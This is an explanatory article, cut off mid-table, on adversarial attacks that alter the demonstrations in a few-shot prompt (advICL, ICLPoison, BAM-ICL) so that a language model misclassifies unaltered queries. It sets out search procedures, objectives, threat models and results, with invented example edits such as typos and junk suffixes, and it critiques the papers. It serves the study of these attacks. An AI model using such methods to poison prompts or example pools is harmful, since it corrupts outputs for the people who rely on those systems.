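# Attacks that alter the demonstrations in a prompt to change a model's answers on unaltered inputs

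## What are demonstrations, and how can altering them change the answer to an unaltered input?

In-context learning is the ability of a language model to carry out a task from a few examples placed in its prompt. The examples are only text that comes before the question, and they don't change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, named the practice and called the examples demonstrations. It distinguished one-shot prompts, which have a single demonstration, from few-shot prompts, which typically had between 10 and 100. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction but no demonstrations. The paper left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or only recognises one it met in training.

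Developers still write prompts this way. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide to its current Claude models, recommends examples as one of the most reliable ways to steer the format, tone and structure of a model's output.

Attackers can also exploit demonstrations. Since 2023, several research groups have shown that small changes to the text of the demonstrations, such as a typo or a swapped word, can make a model misclassify an unaltered input.

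### A prompt with two demonstrations

Here is an invented prompt for sorting restaurant reviews:

```
Decide whether each review is positive or negative.

Review: The soup was hot and the waiter was kind.
Sentiment: positive

Review: We waited an hour and the fish was off.
Sentiment: negative

Review: A lovely evening from start to finish.
Sentiment:
```

The first line is the instruction. The soup review and the fish review, each with its label, are the demonstrations, so this is a 2-shot prompt. The last review is the query, and the model has to fill in the blank after it. The fixed wording repeated for each review ("Review: ... Sentiment: ...") is the template.

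A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To use it as a classifier, we compare only the probabilities of the label words. For example, if the model gives "positive" 0.70, "negative" 0.20 and other tokens a total of 0.10 after the final "Sentiment:", the prediction is "positive".

In symbols, the prompt is

$$p = [\,I;\; s(x_1,y_1),\ldots,s(x_N,y_N);\; s(x,\_)\,]$$

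where $I$ is the instruction, $s$ the template, $x_i$ and $y_i$ the input and label of demonstration number $i$, $x$ the query, and the underscore the blank. With $Y$ for the set of permitted labels, the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c \in Y} P(c \mid p)$$

that is, the label $c$ with the highest probability given the whole prompt. There is a small practical snag when a label is not a single token. The GPT-2 model's tokenizer splits "Negative" into "Neg" and "ative", and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models*, got round this by putting a space in front of the word.

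The probability $P(c \mid p)$ depends on everything in $p$, including the soup review. One rewording of that review might raise "positive" from 0.70 to 0.73, and another might lower it to 0.64. If an attacker finds a rewording that leaves "positive" at 0.44 and "negative" at 0.46, the answer flips to "negative", even though the query is unchanged. The model does not have to be confident in the wrong label, because it answers with whichever label is most probable.

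### What the attacker may change

The attacker replaces the demonstration inputs $x_i$ with altered versions $x_i'$ and leaves the rest alone:

$$p' = [\,I;\; s(x_1',y_1),\ldots,s(x_N',y_N);\; s(x,\_)\,]$$

The attacks described here leave the labels, the instruction, the template, the order of the demonstrations, the query and the model's weights unchanged. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) keeps nearly all of the same things fixed, but in its sentiment experiments an edit may reverse a demonstration's meaning, and the label is then updated to match.

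It therefore matters whether an edit changes the input's meaning. If the attacker changes "kind" to "unkind" and "hot" to "cold" while the label still reads "positive", the demonstration is now mislabeled, even though only its input was edited. Attackers therefore set a perturbation budget, a limit on how much text they may change. *BAM-ICL* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for instance, allows changes to up to three tokens per demonstration. But changing a single word can reverse a review's meaning, even within the budget. Qiu and colleagues criticize earlier work for this problem, naming the attack by Chu and colleagues as one that can alter the meaning a task depends on while keeping the old label.

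Several better-known attacks look similar and differ in what they touch:

- Editing the query changes $x$ itself, and most older attacks on text classifiers work this way.
- Giving wrong labels changes the $y_i$, which does surprisingly little harm when the labels are random: Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, found that it barely lowered accuracy on 12 models.
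- Planting a trigger, the kind of backdoor that Ren, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ICLShield*, study, ties the wrong answer to a hidden phrase, which usually has to turn up in the query too.
- Poisoning training data changes the weights, whereas altered demonstrations act only while the model is running.

Terms in the literature can mislead on that last distinction. *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses "poisoning" for edits to prompt examples, although the attack involves no training.

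### Typos, word swaps and suffixes

Attackers have used three kinds of perturbation. Applied to the soup review, they might look like this:

| Kind | Altered demonstration input |
|---|---|
| None | The soup was hot and the waiter was kind. |
| Character | The soup was hot and the waiter was kidn. |
| Word | The soup was warm and the waiter was kind. |
| Suffix | The soup was hot and the waiter was kind. ledger Onward |

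These lines only illustrate the form. To find out whether any of them would change a particular model's answer, one has to run the model.

advICL, the attack by Wang and colleagues, edits characters and words. *Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Zhou, Qiang and colleagues, 2023) adds suffixes with a method called GGI. BAM-ICL swaps words, and ICLPoison, the attack by He and colleagues, has a version for each kind of edit. The groups disagree about which edits a person would notice. Zhou and colleagues argue that a grammar check easily catches typos and that their own suffixes, though out of place, do not read as gibberish. Chu and colleagues call those suffixes easy to detect.

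Finding an edit that works is harder in text than in images, where research on such attacks began. An image is a grid of numbers, so an attacker can change each pixel by a tiny amount. The gradient (the rate at which the model's error changes with each number) shows whether to raise or lower each value. The attacker repeats this step, recomputing the gradient each time, until the model misclassifies the image, which still looks the same to a person.

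Text can't be changed in such small steps, because there is no word a hundredth of the way from "hot" to "warm". Each token is one item from a fixed vocabulary, and the attacker either replaces it or does not. Adding a three-token suffix to each of eight demonstrations leaves 24 positions to fill, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are roughly $10^{113}$ ways to fill them, far too many to try.

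So attackers work on one position at a time. In a greedy search, they try a number of replacements at one position, keep whichever helps most, and move on to the next. Filling the 24 positions once takes at most 1.2 million trials, and a good shortlist of candidates greatly reduces that number. But a greedy search can miss edits that would succeed, because a word that does nothing alone might have worked with another that the search had already passed over. A failed attack therefore does not prove that no edit within the budget would have succeeded.

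### What the attacker knows and aims for

The attacks differ first in how much of the model the attacker can inspect. With score access, the attacker can submit prompts and see the label probabilities, but not the model's internals. Wang and colleagues work under this condition and acknowledge that it makes the attack slower, because without gradients the attacker has to estimate from repeated trials which edits will help. With gradient access, the attacker can also compute how the model's loss, a measure of its distance from a desired answer, changes with each input token. Zhou and colleagues assume this access, which in practice requires having the model's weights.

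He and colleagues assume the attacker knows much less. Their attacker does not know which model will receive the demonstrations, how many the prompt will hold or what template will join them. The attacker can only prepare the edits on a surrogate model, an openly available one that stands in for the unknown target, and hope that they also work on the target.

BAM-ICL is hard to place on this scale because Chu and colleagues describe an attacker who cannot see the model's internal parameters, yet both stages of their method compute gradients. Such an attacker would need a surrogate model to compute them.

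It also matters whether the attacker knows the query. The basic form of advICL takes one known query and searches for demonstrations that spoil the answer to that query alone. This makes sense as a way to measure how fragile a model is, but it is a little strange as a description of a real adversary, because it requires someone who can read the query in advance and edit the text just above it but cannot edit the query. Wang and colleagues also built a second version to work on queries the attacker has never seen, which they call the more practical threat. Zhou and colleagues look for suffixes that produce the same answer whatever the query, and He and colleagues use a dummy query in place of the real one while they prepare their edits.

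Attacks also differ in the answer the attacker wants. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, so the attacker tries to make $P(y \mid p')$ small, where $y$ is the correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label $y_T$ beforehand and tries to make $P(y_T \mid p')$ large. With only two labels, the two goals are the same for a single query because there is just one wrong answer, but they differ over many queries. A targeted attack that forces "positive" every time makes the model wrong on every negative review and right on every positive one, so even a perfect attack leaves accuracy at 50% on a balanced test set. Zhou and colleagues therefore report accuracy on positive and negative reviews separately.

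### How researchers count successes

Clean accuracy is the share of queries that the model classifies correctly with unaltered demonstrations. The attack success rate is the share of those correct answers that the attack makes wrong. If the model classifies 80 of 100 queries correctly and the attack makes 60 of those 80 answers wrong, clean accuracy is 80% and the attack success rate is 60 out of 80, or 75%.

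Wang and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, eight demonstrations for DBpedia, a dataset in which the task is to sort short articles by topic. Accuracy fell from 77.8% with the original demonstrations to 1.8% with altered ones, an attack success rate of 97.72%. The attack altered the demonstrations separately for each query, so this result does not show that a single altered prompt would cause wrong answers to almost every query.

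Some studies compute the rate from the two accuracies instead. Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Safeguarding the Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, subtract accuracy under attack from clean accuracy and divide by clean accuracy. The result is usually about the same, but it differs if the altered demonstrations correct some earlier mistakes. Suppose that in the example above 5 of the 20 initially wrong answers become right. Accuracy under attack is then 25%, and the formula gives 55 out of 80, about 69%, even though the attack made 60 of the 80 right answers wrong.

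An attack can also have a high success rate against a weak classifier. On TREC, a dataset of questions to sort by type, the older model GPT2-XL had only 31.4% clean accuracy with eight demonstrations, so it was wrong on most questions even before the attack. The attack lowered its accuracy to 7.4%, and Wang and colleagues report a success rate of 76.12%.

### Who could alter a demonstration

The risk arises when someone else has a chance to alter the demonstrations, since a person who writes a prompt for their own use has no reason to sabotage it.

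One such person is a publisher who, as Zhou and colleagues imagine, releases a model together with ready-made demonstrations that the end user never sees. Public prompt libraries create a similar opportunity. The software company LangChain runs one, and The Hacker News (2025) reported that researchers at Noma Security had found that an attacker could upload an agent (a packaged model with its settings) that secretly routed its users' messages through the attacker's server. A later security brief from CraftedSignal (2026) describes a flaw in LangChain's tools that let a malicious public prompt harm the software that loaded it. Neither case involved altered demonstrations, but they show that people load prompts written by strangers and that a stranger can exploit this.

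The usual explanation for why a publisher would alter only the demonstration inputs is concealment. Somebody who controls the entire prompt could also rewrite the instruction, and somebody who controls the model could change its weights. Chu and colleagues give concealment as their reason for keeping the original labels, since someone who checks the instruction and finds every label correct may miss an odd word in a review. This is plausible, but it makes the threat depend on how carefully people read.

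The restriction fits a contributor of examples much better. Many systems draw their demonstrations from a large collection of examples, and He and colleagues assume an attacker who controls part of such a collection. LangChain's *Few-shot prompting with LangSmith datasets* advises developers to record samples from a live system, filter them by user feedback or other criteria, and reuse the good ones as demonstrations. A user of such a system writes the input, which is the part of the demonstration that these attacks alter, and the system supplies the output that will serve as its label. The user can't choose which query will later follow the demonstration.

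## How does a search over typos and word swaps flip a single prediction?

Wang and colleagues posted advICL, the first published attack of this kind, in May 2023. Later that year, *Fooling GPT with Adversarial In-Context Examples for Text Classification* (Ranjan et al., 2023) also described its method as the first, and reported that slight edits to the examples cut a model's performance by up to 50%.

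advICL consists largely of older parts. Its edits come from *TextBugger* (2018), an attack that misspells or replaces words in the text a classifier is reading. Its search comes from a software package for attacks on text classifiers, in which Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, rebuilt 16 published attacks from shared components. One of their examples replaces "Perfect" with "Spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor", and a classifier that was 99% sure the text was positive becomes certain that it is negative. That edit changes the query. Wang and colleagues added a mask that puts the query off limits and leaves only the demonstrations open to editing.

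### From a ranked list of words to a wrong answer

The search tries to make the correct label as improbable as it can. With $y$ for the correct label and $p'$ for the prompt with altered demonstrations, the objective is

$$\min_{x_1',\ldots,x_N'} P(y \mid p') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_i') \ge 0.8 \ \text{ for every } i$$

where sim measures how close an altered input stays to its original. In practice advICL does not look for the lowest possible value. It edits one word after another and stops as soon as the model's answer changes.

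It first decides which words to edit. For each word $w$ in the demonstrations, advICL deletes the word, runs the model on the query again and records how far the probability of the correct label drops:

$$D_w = P(y \mid p) - P(y \mid p \setminus w)$$

Here $p \setminus w$ is the prompt without the word $w$. A large $D_w$ means the word was supporting the correct answer. The search ranks the words of all the demonstrations in a single list, highest score first, so it may edit several words in one demonstration and none in the next.

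advICL works down the list from the top and tries four edits on each word: inserting a character, deleting one, swapping two neighboring characters, and replacing the whole word. *TextBugger* gives examples for "foolish", which becomes "f oolish", "folish", "fooilsh" and "silly". Misspellings made sense in 2018 because many classifiers used a fixed dictionary and treated any misspelled word as unknown, so one wrong letter effectively removed the word. A language model instead splits a misspelled word into smaller tokens, and the effect is harder to predict.

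advICL keeps whichever edit lowers the correct label's probability most. Take the restaurant prompt again, where the model gave "positive" 0.70 for the query about a lovely evening. Suppose "kind" and "waiter" in the soup review come out at the top of the list. With invented numbers, the next steps might go like this:

| Edit | "kind" becomes | P(positive) | "waiter" becomes | P(positive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
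| Insertion | k ind | 0.63 | wa iter | 0.49 |
| Deletion | knd | 0.55 | water | 0.44 |
| Swap | knid | 0.59 | watier | 0.47 |
| Word swap | gentle | 0.68 | server | 0.53 |

The search keeps "knd" and moves on to "waiter" with that typo in place. It keeps the swap to "water" because "positive" has fallen to 0.44 and "negative" now leads with 0.46. The answer has flipped, so the search ends. The demonstration now reads "The soup was hot and the water was knd", still with the label "positive". If the list had run out before the answer flipped, the attack on this query would have counted as a failure.

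Two rules from Morris and colleagues' software further limit which words the search can edit. It may not edit stopwords (very common words such as "the"), and it may not edit the same word twice. The ranking is only a rough guide, because the procedure ranks the words once, at the start, by the effect of deleting them, but then mostly misspells them.

Wang and colleagues' text says that the search picks the most damaging edit within the similarity limit, but in their pseudocode the search stops the first time an edit breaks the limit, as in *TextBugger*. Stopping early would make the search fail more often. Morris and colleagues' software treats an edit that breaks a constraint as invalid, so the experiments probably followed the text.

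### A separate limit for each demonstration

advICL sets no maximum number of edits. The similarity limit alone keeps the search from scrambling everything. To apply it, Wang and colleagues use the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for sentences with similar meanings. They compare the embeddings $\mathbf{e}$ of the original and the altered input by cosine similarity:

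$$\mathrm{sim}(x_i, x_i') = \frac{\mathbf{e}(x_i) \cdot \mathbf{e}(x_i')}{\lVert \mathbf{e}(x_i) \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{e}(x_i') \rVert}$$

The value is 1 when the two embeddings point the same way, and every demonstration has to stay at 0.8 or above. (The software settings name an angular version of the measure, but on its usual definition a limit of 0.8 there equals a cosine of about 0.81, so this hardly matters.)

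*TextBugger* applies the same threshold to the text as a whole. This works less well for a prompt because the unaltered demonstrations can keep the overall similarity high even when one is badly altered. Suppose, as a simplification, that a prompt's similarity were the average over its eight demonstrations. If seven were intact at 1.0 and one were badly altered at 0.2, the average would be 0.9 and the prompt would pass. A separate threshold for each demonstration would reject the altered one.

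Wang and colleagues tested the difference on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. Human annotators read successful attacks on LLaMA-7B and judged whether the altered demonstrations were coherent, grammatical and fluent. This is the share that passed on all three counts:

| Demonstrations | One limit for the whole prompt | A limit for each demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 88% |
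| 4 | 65% | 89% |
| 8 | 74% | 90% |

The gap is already wide with a single demonstration, perhaps because the comparison there also includes the fixed text around it. Wang and colleagues don't report how the success rate under the tighter limit compares with the rate under the looser one.

On the other three datasets, between 90% and 96% of cases passed. I would be careful with these ratings because three of the four edits are misspellings, yet about nine in ten cases passed a check that included grammar.

 

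The paper doesn't give the number of annotators or a score for unaltered demonstrations, which some readers might also have failed. Wang and colleagues also report average similarities of about 94% to 99%, but they computed these over whole prompts, so the unaltered text raises the figures.

### A footballer becomes an artist

Wang and colleagues print one successful attack in full. LLaMA-7B has to sort articles from DBpedia into 14 topics, among them Company, Athlete, Artist, Plant and Film. The query is a short biography of David Brightwell, an English former footballer who played for Manchester City, and with the original demonstrations the model answers "Athlete" with a probability of 89%. The attack then makes three small edits to the four demonstrations above it:

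| Demonstration | Label | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| A river in Romania | Nature | "River" becomes "Rievr" |
| A plant from Madagascar | Plant | a change to one "plant" |
| A frog found in Peru | Animal | none |
| A record by the band Straylight Run | Album | the singer's surname "DaRosa" becomes "DRosa" |

The model now answers "Artist" with 48% probability, the highest of the 14 labels. The biography still describes a professional footballer and lists the clubs he played for.

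None of the four demonstrations is labeled Athlete or Artist, so the attack did not work by spoiling an example of either topic. The query was not a borderline case either, since the model started at 89%. A person who noticed the edits would probably take them for ordinary typos. Wang and colleagues chose this single case to illustrate a success, so we can't tell from it how many edits a typical attack needs.

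### Results with eight demonstrations

Wang and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B, which is LLaMA-7B trained further on ChatGPT and GPT-4 conversations that users had shared online. They used the DBpedia, SST-2 and TREC datasets, plus RTE, where the model decides whether one statement follows from another. For each query, they drew the demonstrations at random from the training data, and averaged the results over five draws. Every accuracy in their main results is a multiple of 0.2 points, which would fit 500 trials per setting, for instance 100 queries with five draws each.

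With eight demonstrations, the results were as follows (all but the number of labels in percent):

| Dataset | Labels | LLaMA-7B, clean accuracy | LLaMA-7B, accuracy under attack | LLaMA-7B, success rate | GPT2-XL, success rate | Vicuna-7B, success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 14 | 77.8 | 1.8 | 97.72 | 99.38 | 96.14 |
| RTE | 2 | 61.8 | 0.0 | 100.00 | 97.70 | 99.11 |
| TREC | 6 | 58.4 | 5.4 | 90.75 | 76.12 | 79.40 |
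| SST-2 | 2 | 92.2 | 40.2 | 56.42 | 82.15 | 67.08 |

Success rates with one or four demonstrations were lower throughout.

Accuracy on RTE fell to 0.0%, even though guessing would get about half of a two-label test right, because the attack uses each query's correct label to search for edits that push the model away from it. The model's clean accuracy was also already low at 61.8%, not far above guessing, and many of its correct answers may have won by only a slim margin.

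Models with higher clean accuracy did not consistently resist the attack better. They did on SST-2, where LLaMA-7B had the highest clean accuracy of the three models and the lowest attack success rate, while GPT2-XL had the lowest accuracy and the highest success rate. But on TREC the most accurate model was the easiest to attack, and on DBpedia LLaMA-7B showed almost no resistance despite a clean accuracy of 77.8%.

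GPT2-XL dates from 2019 and the other two models from early 2023, and all three are far behind current systems. The figures show that the attack could work very well on small early models, but they are not an estimate of the risk to a model released in 2026. Yu and colleagues got much lower rates even on LLaMA-2-7B, the direct successor to one of the three.

Wang and colleagues also tested advICL on SST-2 with a second template. The usual template opens with an instruction and marks each part with "Review:" and "Sentiment:", while the alternative has only the sentence with its label on the line below. Against LLaMA-7B with eight demonstrations, the attack's success rate was 56.42% with the usual template and 87.05% with the alternative. They conclude that advICL performs stably under different templates.

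That conclusion needs some care, because they reran the attack from scratch on the new template. The result shows that the search can find harmful edits under another wording, but not that edits prepared under one template still work after the template changes. A jump of 30 points is also not especially stable. Part of it may come from a weaker classifier, since LLaMA-7B's clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 75.6% without the instruction and markers. GPT2-XL's fell to 49.8%, no better than guessing, so its attack success rate of 95.92% means little.

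### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs to see the query in advance and, in theory, to know its correct label. The label is less of an obstacle, because an attacker who only wants to change the model's answer can use the model's original answer instead. The two are the same whenever the model is right.

Each query needs its own search, which can take many runs of the model. With eight articles of 50 words each, ranking the 400 words takes 400 runs, and trying four edits on each word takes up to 1,600 more, for a total of about 2,000 runs over the full prompt. The search usually takes fewer because it skips stopwords and stops at the first flip, but Yu and colleagues still left models such as LLaMA-2-70B out of their direct attacks because attacking them was "expensive and slow".

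Greedy search needs less computation than many other search methods. Morris and colleagues found that some of the more thorough methods took over four days to attack 1,000 long film reviews, even though the classifiers they attacked were much smaller than the language models that are prompted with demonstrations.

An outsider also needs the model to return label probabilities. The commercial services that *TextBugger* targeted did return them but limited free use, so an attacker has to consider the number of runs as well as the time they take.

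### Would random typos do the same?

Wang and colleagues did not compare advICL with random edits of the same size, so their success rates reflect both how well the search chooses its edits and how easily the model's answer changes when anything in the prompt changes.

*TextBugger* included a random baseline that changed 10% of the words in each sentence and had hardly any effect, which suggests that choosing the right words matters a good deal. But its targets were small sentiment classifiers that predate prompting, and it edited the text to be classified rather than demonstrations.

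Newer evidence from language models is less reassuring. *perturber* (2026), which introduces a tool for making harmless edits to test questions, reports that swapping easily confused words left average accuracy almost unchanged on every model. Around fifty answers still changed on each model, but about as many became right as became wrong. Those edits were to the questions. Qiu and colleagues edited demonstrations instead, and found that this could do harm even when they chose which ones to alter at random and kept every label correct. But their edits were deliberate and included negations, so this was not a test of random typos either.

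A fair control would also have to match the number of attempts, because advICL may try well over a thousand prompts on one query and needs only one to work. If a random edit had a 1 in 500 chance of flipping the answer, and attempts were independent, at least one of 1,000 random attempts would succeed with probability $1 - (499/500)^{1000}$, or about 86%. This is only an illustration, since real attempts are not independent and nobody has measured the 1 in 500 figure. But a random search with the same number of model runs could also reach a high success rate, and only a direct comparison would show how much ranking the words helps.

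## How do attacks work through hidden states and embeddings?

advICL judges each edit by its effect on the label probabilities for one known query. Two later attacks prepare their edits without the query the victim will ask, and both use numbers inside the model as a guide. ICLPoison, by He and colleagues, tries to disturb the model's hidden states. BAM-ICL, by Chu and colleagues, works out its changes on the embeddings and then turns them back into words.

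An embedding here is the list of numbers that a language model first looks up for each token. (The sentence encoder in advICL instead produces one list for a whole sentence.) The lists then pass through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA-2-7B. Each layer recalculates every token's list and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The result is the token's hidden state at that layer.

The hidden states of the last token matter most because the model predicts the next word from them. In the restaurant prompt, the last token is the colon after the final "Sentiment". Its embedding is the same in every prompt, but its hidden states depend on the soup review and everything else above it.

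### An objective with no answer in it

The ICLPoison attacker knows neither the query nor the victim's model, so they have no label probability to lower. Instead, they edit the input of one demonstration at a time and measure how far the last token's hidden states move in a surrogate model. The surrogate's prompt contains the demonstration, its label and a dummy query from the same task.

With $h_l(x)$ for the last token's hidden state at layer $l$ when the demonstration's input is $x$, the change at that layer is

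$$d_l(x,x') = \left\lVert \frac{h_l(x)}{\lVert h_l(x)\rVert} - \frac{h_l(x')}{\lVert h_l(x')\rVert} \right\rVert$$

Dividing each hidden state by its length puts all layers on the same scale, since the raw numbers can be much larger in some layers than others. The distance between two scaled states is 0 if they point the same way, about 1.41 if they are at right angles, and 2 if they point in opposite directions.

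The attacker then looks for the edit that makes the smallest of these changes as large as possible:

$$\max_{x'} \; \min_{l} \; d_l(x,x')$$

where $x'$ has to stay within the perturbation budget. The formula contains neither a correct answer nor a wrong one. ICLPoison degrades accuracy without choosing what the model should answer instead, and it relies on the assumption that a large enough disturbance will spoil the prediction.

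### Why the smallest change counts

Suppose a model had three layers and the attacker had to choose between two edits. The numbers are invented:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Average | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Edit B | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

ICLPoison picks edit B because that edit changes every layer by at least 0.20. An attacker who maximized the average change across layers would pick edit A, which barely changes the first layer.

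This choice comes from an experiment that appears only in an earlier version of the paper. He and colleagues left the text unchanged and added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to the hidden states of LLaMA-2-7B as it classified SST-2 reviews from five demonstrations. They set the noise to 0.1, 0.3 or 1 times the natural spread of the hidden states, and added it either at every layer or only at the layer whose hidden state was most useful for the task. Accuracy fell more when they added noise at every layer, so they concluded that an attack should not concentrate on one.

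The experiment is only weak evidence for the choice. Adding noise at every layer also adds more noise in total, so the result may only mean that more noise does more harm. The experiment also doesn't compare the minimum with an obvious alternative such as the average.

Another possible drawback, this one practical, is that later layers have little influence on the search. The last token starts from the same embedding whatever comes before it, so its hidden states probably change least in the early layers, where it has taken in little from the demonstration. If so, the minimum would usually come from an early layer. He and colleagues don't report which layer it came from.

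### Five words, five letters or five tokens

ICLPoison comes in three versions, each with a budget of five changes per demonstration.

Much like advICL, synonym replacement first deletes each word in turn, but it ranks the words by how far each deletion moves the hidden states. For each of the top five words, it tries candidate replacements from GloVe, a published set of word embeddings, and keeps whichever moves the hidden states most. GloVe places words close together if they appear in similar contexts, so its neighbors are not always synonyms. In He and colleagues' examples, "crude oil" becomes "coarse oil" and "United States" becomes "West States".

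Character replacement does the same with single characters. It ranks characters by the effect of deleting each one, picks five, and tries letters, digits, punctuation marks and spaces as replacements for each. After the attack, one sports report begins "Roger Federgr believDs he is now cfpable of winning".

The suffix version starts by adding five random tokens to the end of the input. It then goes through them in order, tries every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeps the best. For example, it added "Anti Africa OH Min==" after a sentence about a tree dropping its fruit.

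Preparing one SST-2 example on LLaMA-2-7B took an average of 197 seconds with character changes, 343 with synonyms and 571 with a suffix. At 343 seconds each, SST-2's roughly 67,000 training examples would take almost nine months on one machine, so the researchers presumably altered only a sample. However, an attacker can prepare the examples in advance and reuse them for any number of queries.

### Damage on six open models

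He and colleagues tested all three versions on six openly available models with between 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, released between 2021 and 2023. They prepared the edits on the same model they attacked. Each prompt had five demonstrations, drawn at random from a pool in which every example had been altered. The accuracies are averages over five runs.

Besides SST-2, they used CoLA (is this sentence acceptable English?), Emo (the emotion in a Twitter message), Poem (the sentiment of a line of verse) and AG News (the topic of a news item). Averaging their accuracies over the six models gives the following, in percent:

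| Dataset | Guessing | Clean | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50 | 84 | 18 | 24 | 19 |
| CoLA | 50 | 60 | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| Emo | 25 | 65 | 11 | 15 | 11 |
| Poem | 33 | 60 | 13 | 18 | 13 |
| AG News | 25 | 68 | 13 | 18 | 13 |

(For synonyms on Emo with LLaMA-2-7B, the paper prints both 11.9 and 14.9. The average here uses the first.)

The models differ little from one another. These are their averages over the five datasets:

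| Model | Clean | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 65 | 13 | 19 | 14 |
| GPT-J-6B | 65 | 13 | 16 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 66 | 14 | 18 | 15 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 72 | 15 | 22 | 15 |
| Falcon-7B | 68 | 13 | 18 | 14 |
| MPT-7B | 68 | 15 | 18 | 14 |

Character edits did the least damage in all 30 combinations of model and dataset. Synonyms and suffixes were about equally harmful, and each did the most damage in roughly half the cases. He and colleagues suggest that changing a letter usually alters the meaning less than changing a word, and so moves the hidden states less. That is plausible, but they don't publish how far the hidden states moved, which would have allowed a direct check.

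The comparison is valuable because no other study tests all three kinds of edit under one objective, but the budgets aren't really equal. Changing five letters alters a text less than changing five words. Five words are also a large part of a short text. The average input has about 15 tokens in SST-2 and about 10 in CoLA, so the synonym version may replace around half of a CoLA sentence. Five words are a small fraction of the average AG News input, which has 62 tokens, yet accuracy fell just as far.

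On CoLA, these edits also make the label "acceptable" false without changing it, because a sentence that ends in a string of unrelated tokens or contains five typos is no longer acceptable English.

Synonyms were the hardest to spot. On SST-2, the perplexity scores for LLaMA-2-7B were 5.48 for the original inputs, 6.66 with synonyms, 7.45 with characters and 7.75 with suffixes. These scores are logarithms, so the actual perplexities of the altered texts were about 3, 7 and 10 times those of the originals. The grammar checker Grammarly found only slightly more errors in the texts with synonyms than in the originals.

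Smaller budgets also did harm. This is the accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B on SST-2 as the number of changes per demonstration rises:

| Changes | Synonyms | Characters | Suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 70.1 | 73.5 | 69.3 |
| 2 | 52.9 | 57.2 | 50.8 |
| 3 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 34.9 |
| 4 | 26.4 | 32.7 | 25.1 |
| 5 | 18.5 | 26.8 | 20.4 |

An attacker who controls only part of the pool can still lower accuracy. Altering 10% of the pool with synonyms reduced accuracy from 88.6% to 75.6%. At that rate, a prompt with five random demonstrations has a 41% chance of containing at least one altered example. If prompts without altered examples were unaffected, accuracy on the rest must have dropped by about 32 points. The same calculation for a pool with 20% altered examples also gives 32 points. The earlier version of the paper reported smaller losses at both rates.

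### Scores below guessing

These results are puzzlingly low. SST-2 has two labels, so a model that learned nothing from its demonstrations should still get about half the answers right. The model's accuracy was 18%, so if every answer was either "positive" or "negative", reversing them all would have made 82% correct. To be wrong that often, the model would have to identify the correct answer and then give the other one. Nothing in the ICLPoison objective encourages that, and the attacker doesn't know the query.

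He and colleagues don't explain this. One possible reason is that they used each model's default way of generating text, which they mention in a footnote. If they let the model write freely, it may often have written something that was not a label, and they would have counted that as an error. In that case the attack mostly stops the model from doing the task, and accuracy would have been much higher if they had taken the more probable of the two labels as the answer. The results on the other datasets fit this explanation, since they are also below guessing, at similar levels whether there are two, three or four labels.

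The study uses random labels as a baseline but not random edits, which the tests of advICL also lack. We therefore can't tell how much of the damage depends on choosing edits by their effect on the hidden states. Edits prepared on LLaMA-2-7B also lowered the accuracy of GPT-4, a much stronger model, by about 10 points on average.

### Sharing a budget among demonstrations

ICLPoison gives every demonstration the same budget. Chu and colleagues argue that this wastes part of it, because some demonstrations influence the answer more than others. BAM-ICL has one total budget and gives more of it to the demonstrations where changes do the most harm.

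It also has a more direct aim. With $\mathcal{L}$ for the model's loss on the query's true answer $y$, BAM-ICL looks for altered inputs that solve

$$\max_{x_1',\ldots,x_n'} \mathcal{L}(p', y)$$

within the budget. The loss is high when the model gives the true answer a low probability, so this attack pushes the model away from the right label, whereas ICLPoison only disturbs it. The paper describes hijacking as steering a model toward outputs of the attacker's choice, but this objective doesn't name one. It accepts any wrong answer.

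The first stage takes place offline, before the real demonstrations arrive. The attacker needs sample data of the same kind as the target task, and uses it to build a prompt with $n$ demonstrations and a query. The method, projected gradient ascent, works on the embeddings of all the demonstrations together. It starts with a change $\Delta$ of zero and repeats

$$\Delta \leftarrow \mathrm{Proj}_{\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \epsilon}\left(\Delta + \alpha \nabla_{\Delta} \mathcal{L}\right)$$

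The gradient $\nabla_{\Delta}\mathcal{L}$ gives the direction to move the embeddings to raise the loss, and $\alpha$ sets the step size. If the total change is longer than the limit $\epsilon$, the projection shrinks it to that length. This small-step method comes from attacks on images. It works here because embeddings can be changed by small amounts and, at this stage, needn't match any real word.

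When the steps are finished, some demonstrations have moved further than others. If $e_i$ is the original embedding of demonstration $i$ and $\delta_i$ is the change to it, its share of the budget is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\lVert \delta_i \rVert / \lVert e_i \rVert}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} \lVert \delta_j \rVert / \lVert e_j \rVert}$$

that is, its relative change divided by the sum of all the relative changes. Here is an invented example with three demonstrations and a total budget of 0.6:

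| Demonstration | Length of embedding | Length of change | Relative change | Share | Learned budget | Equal budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
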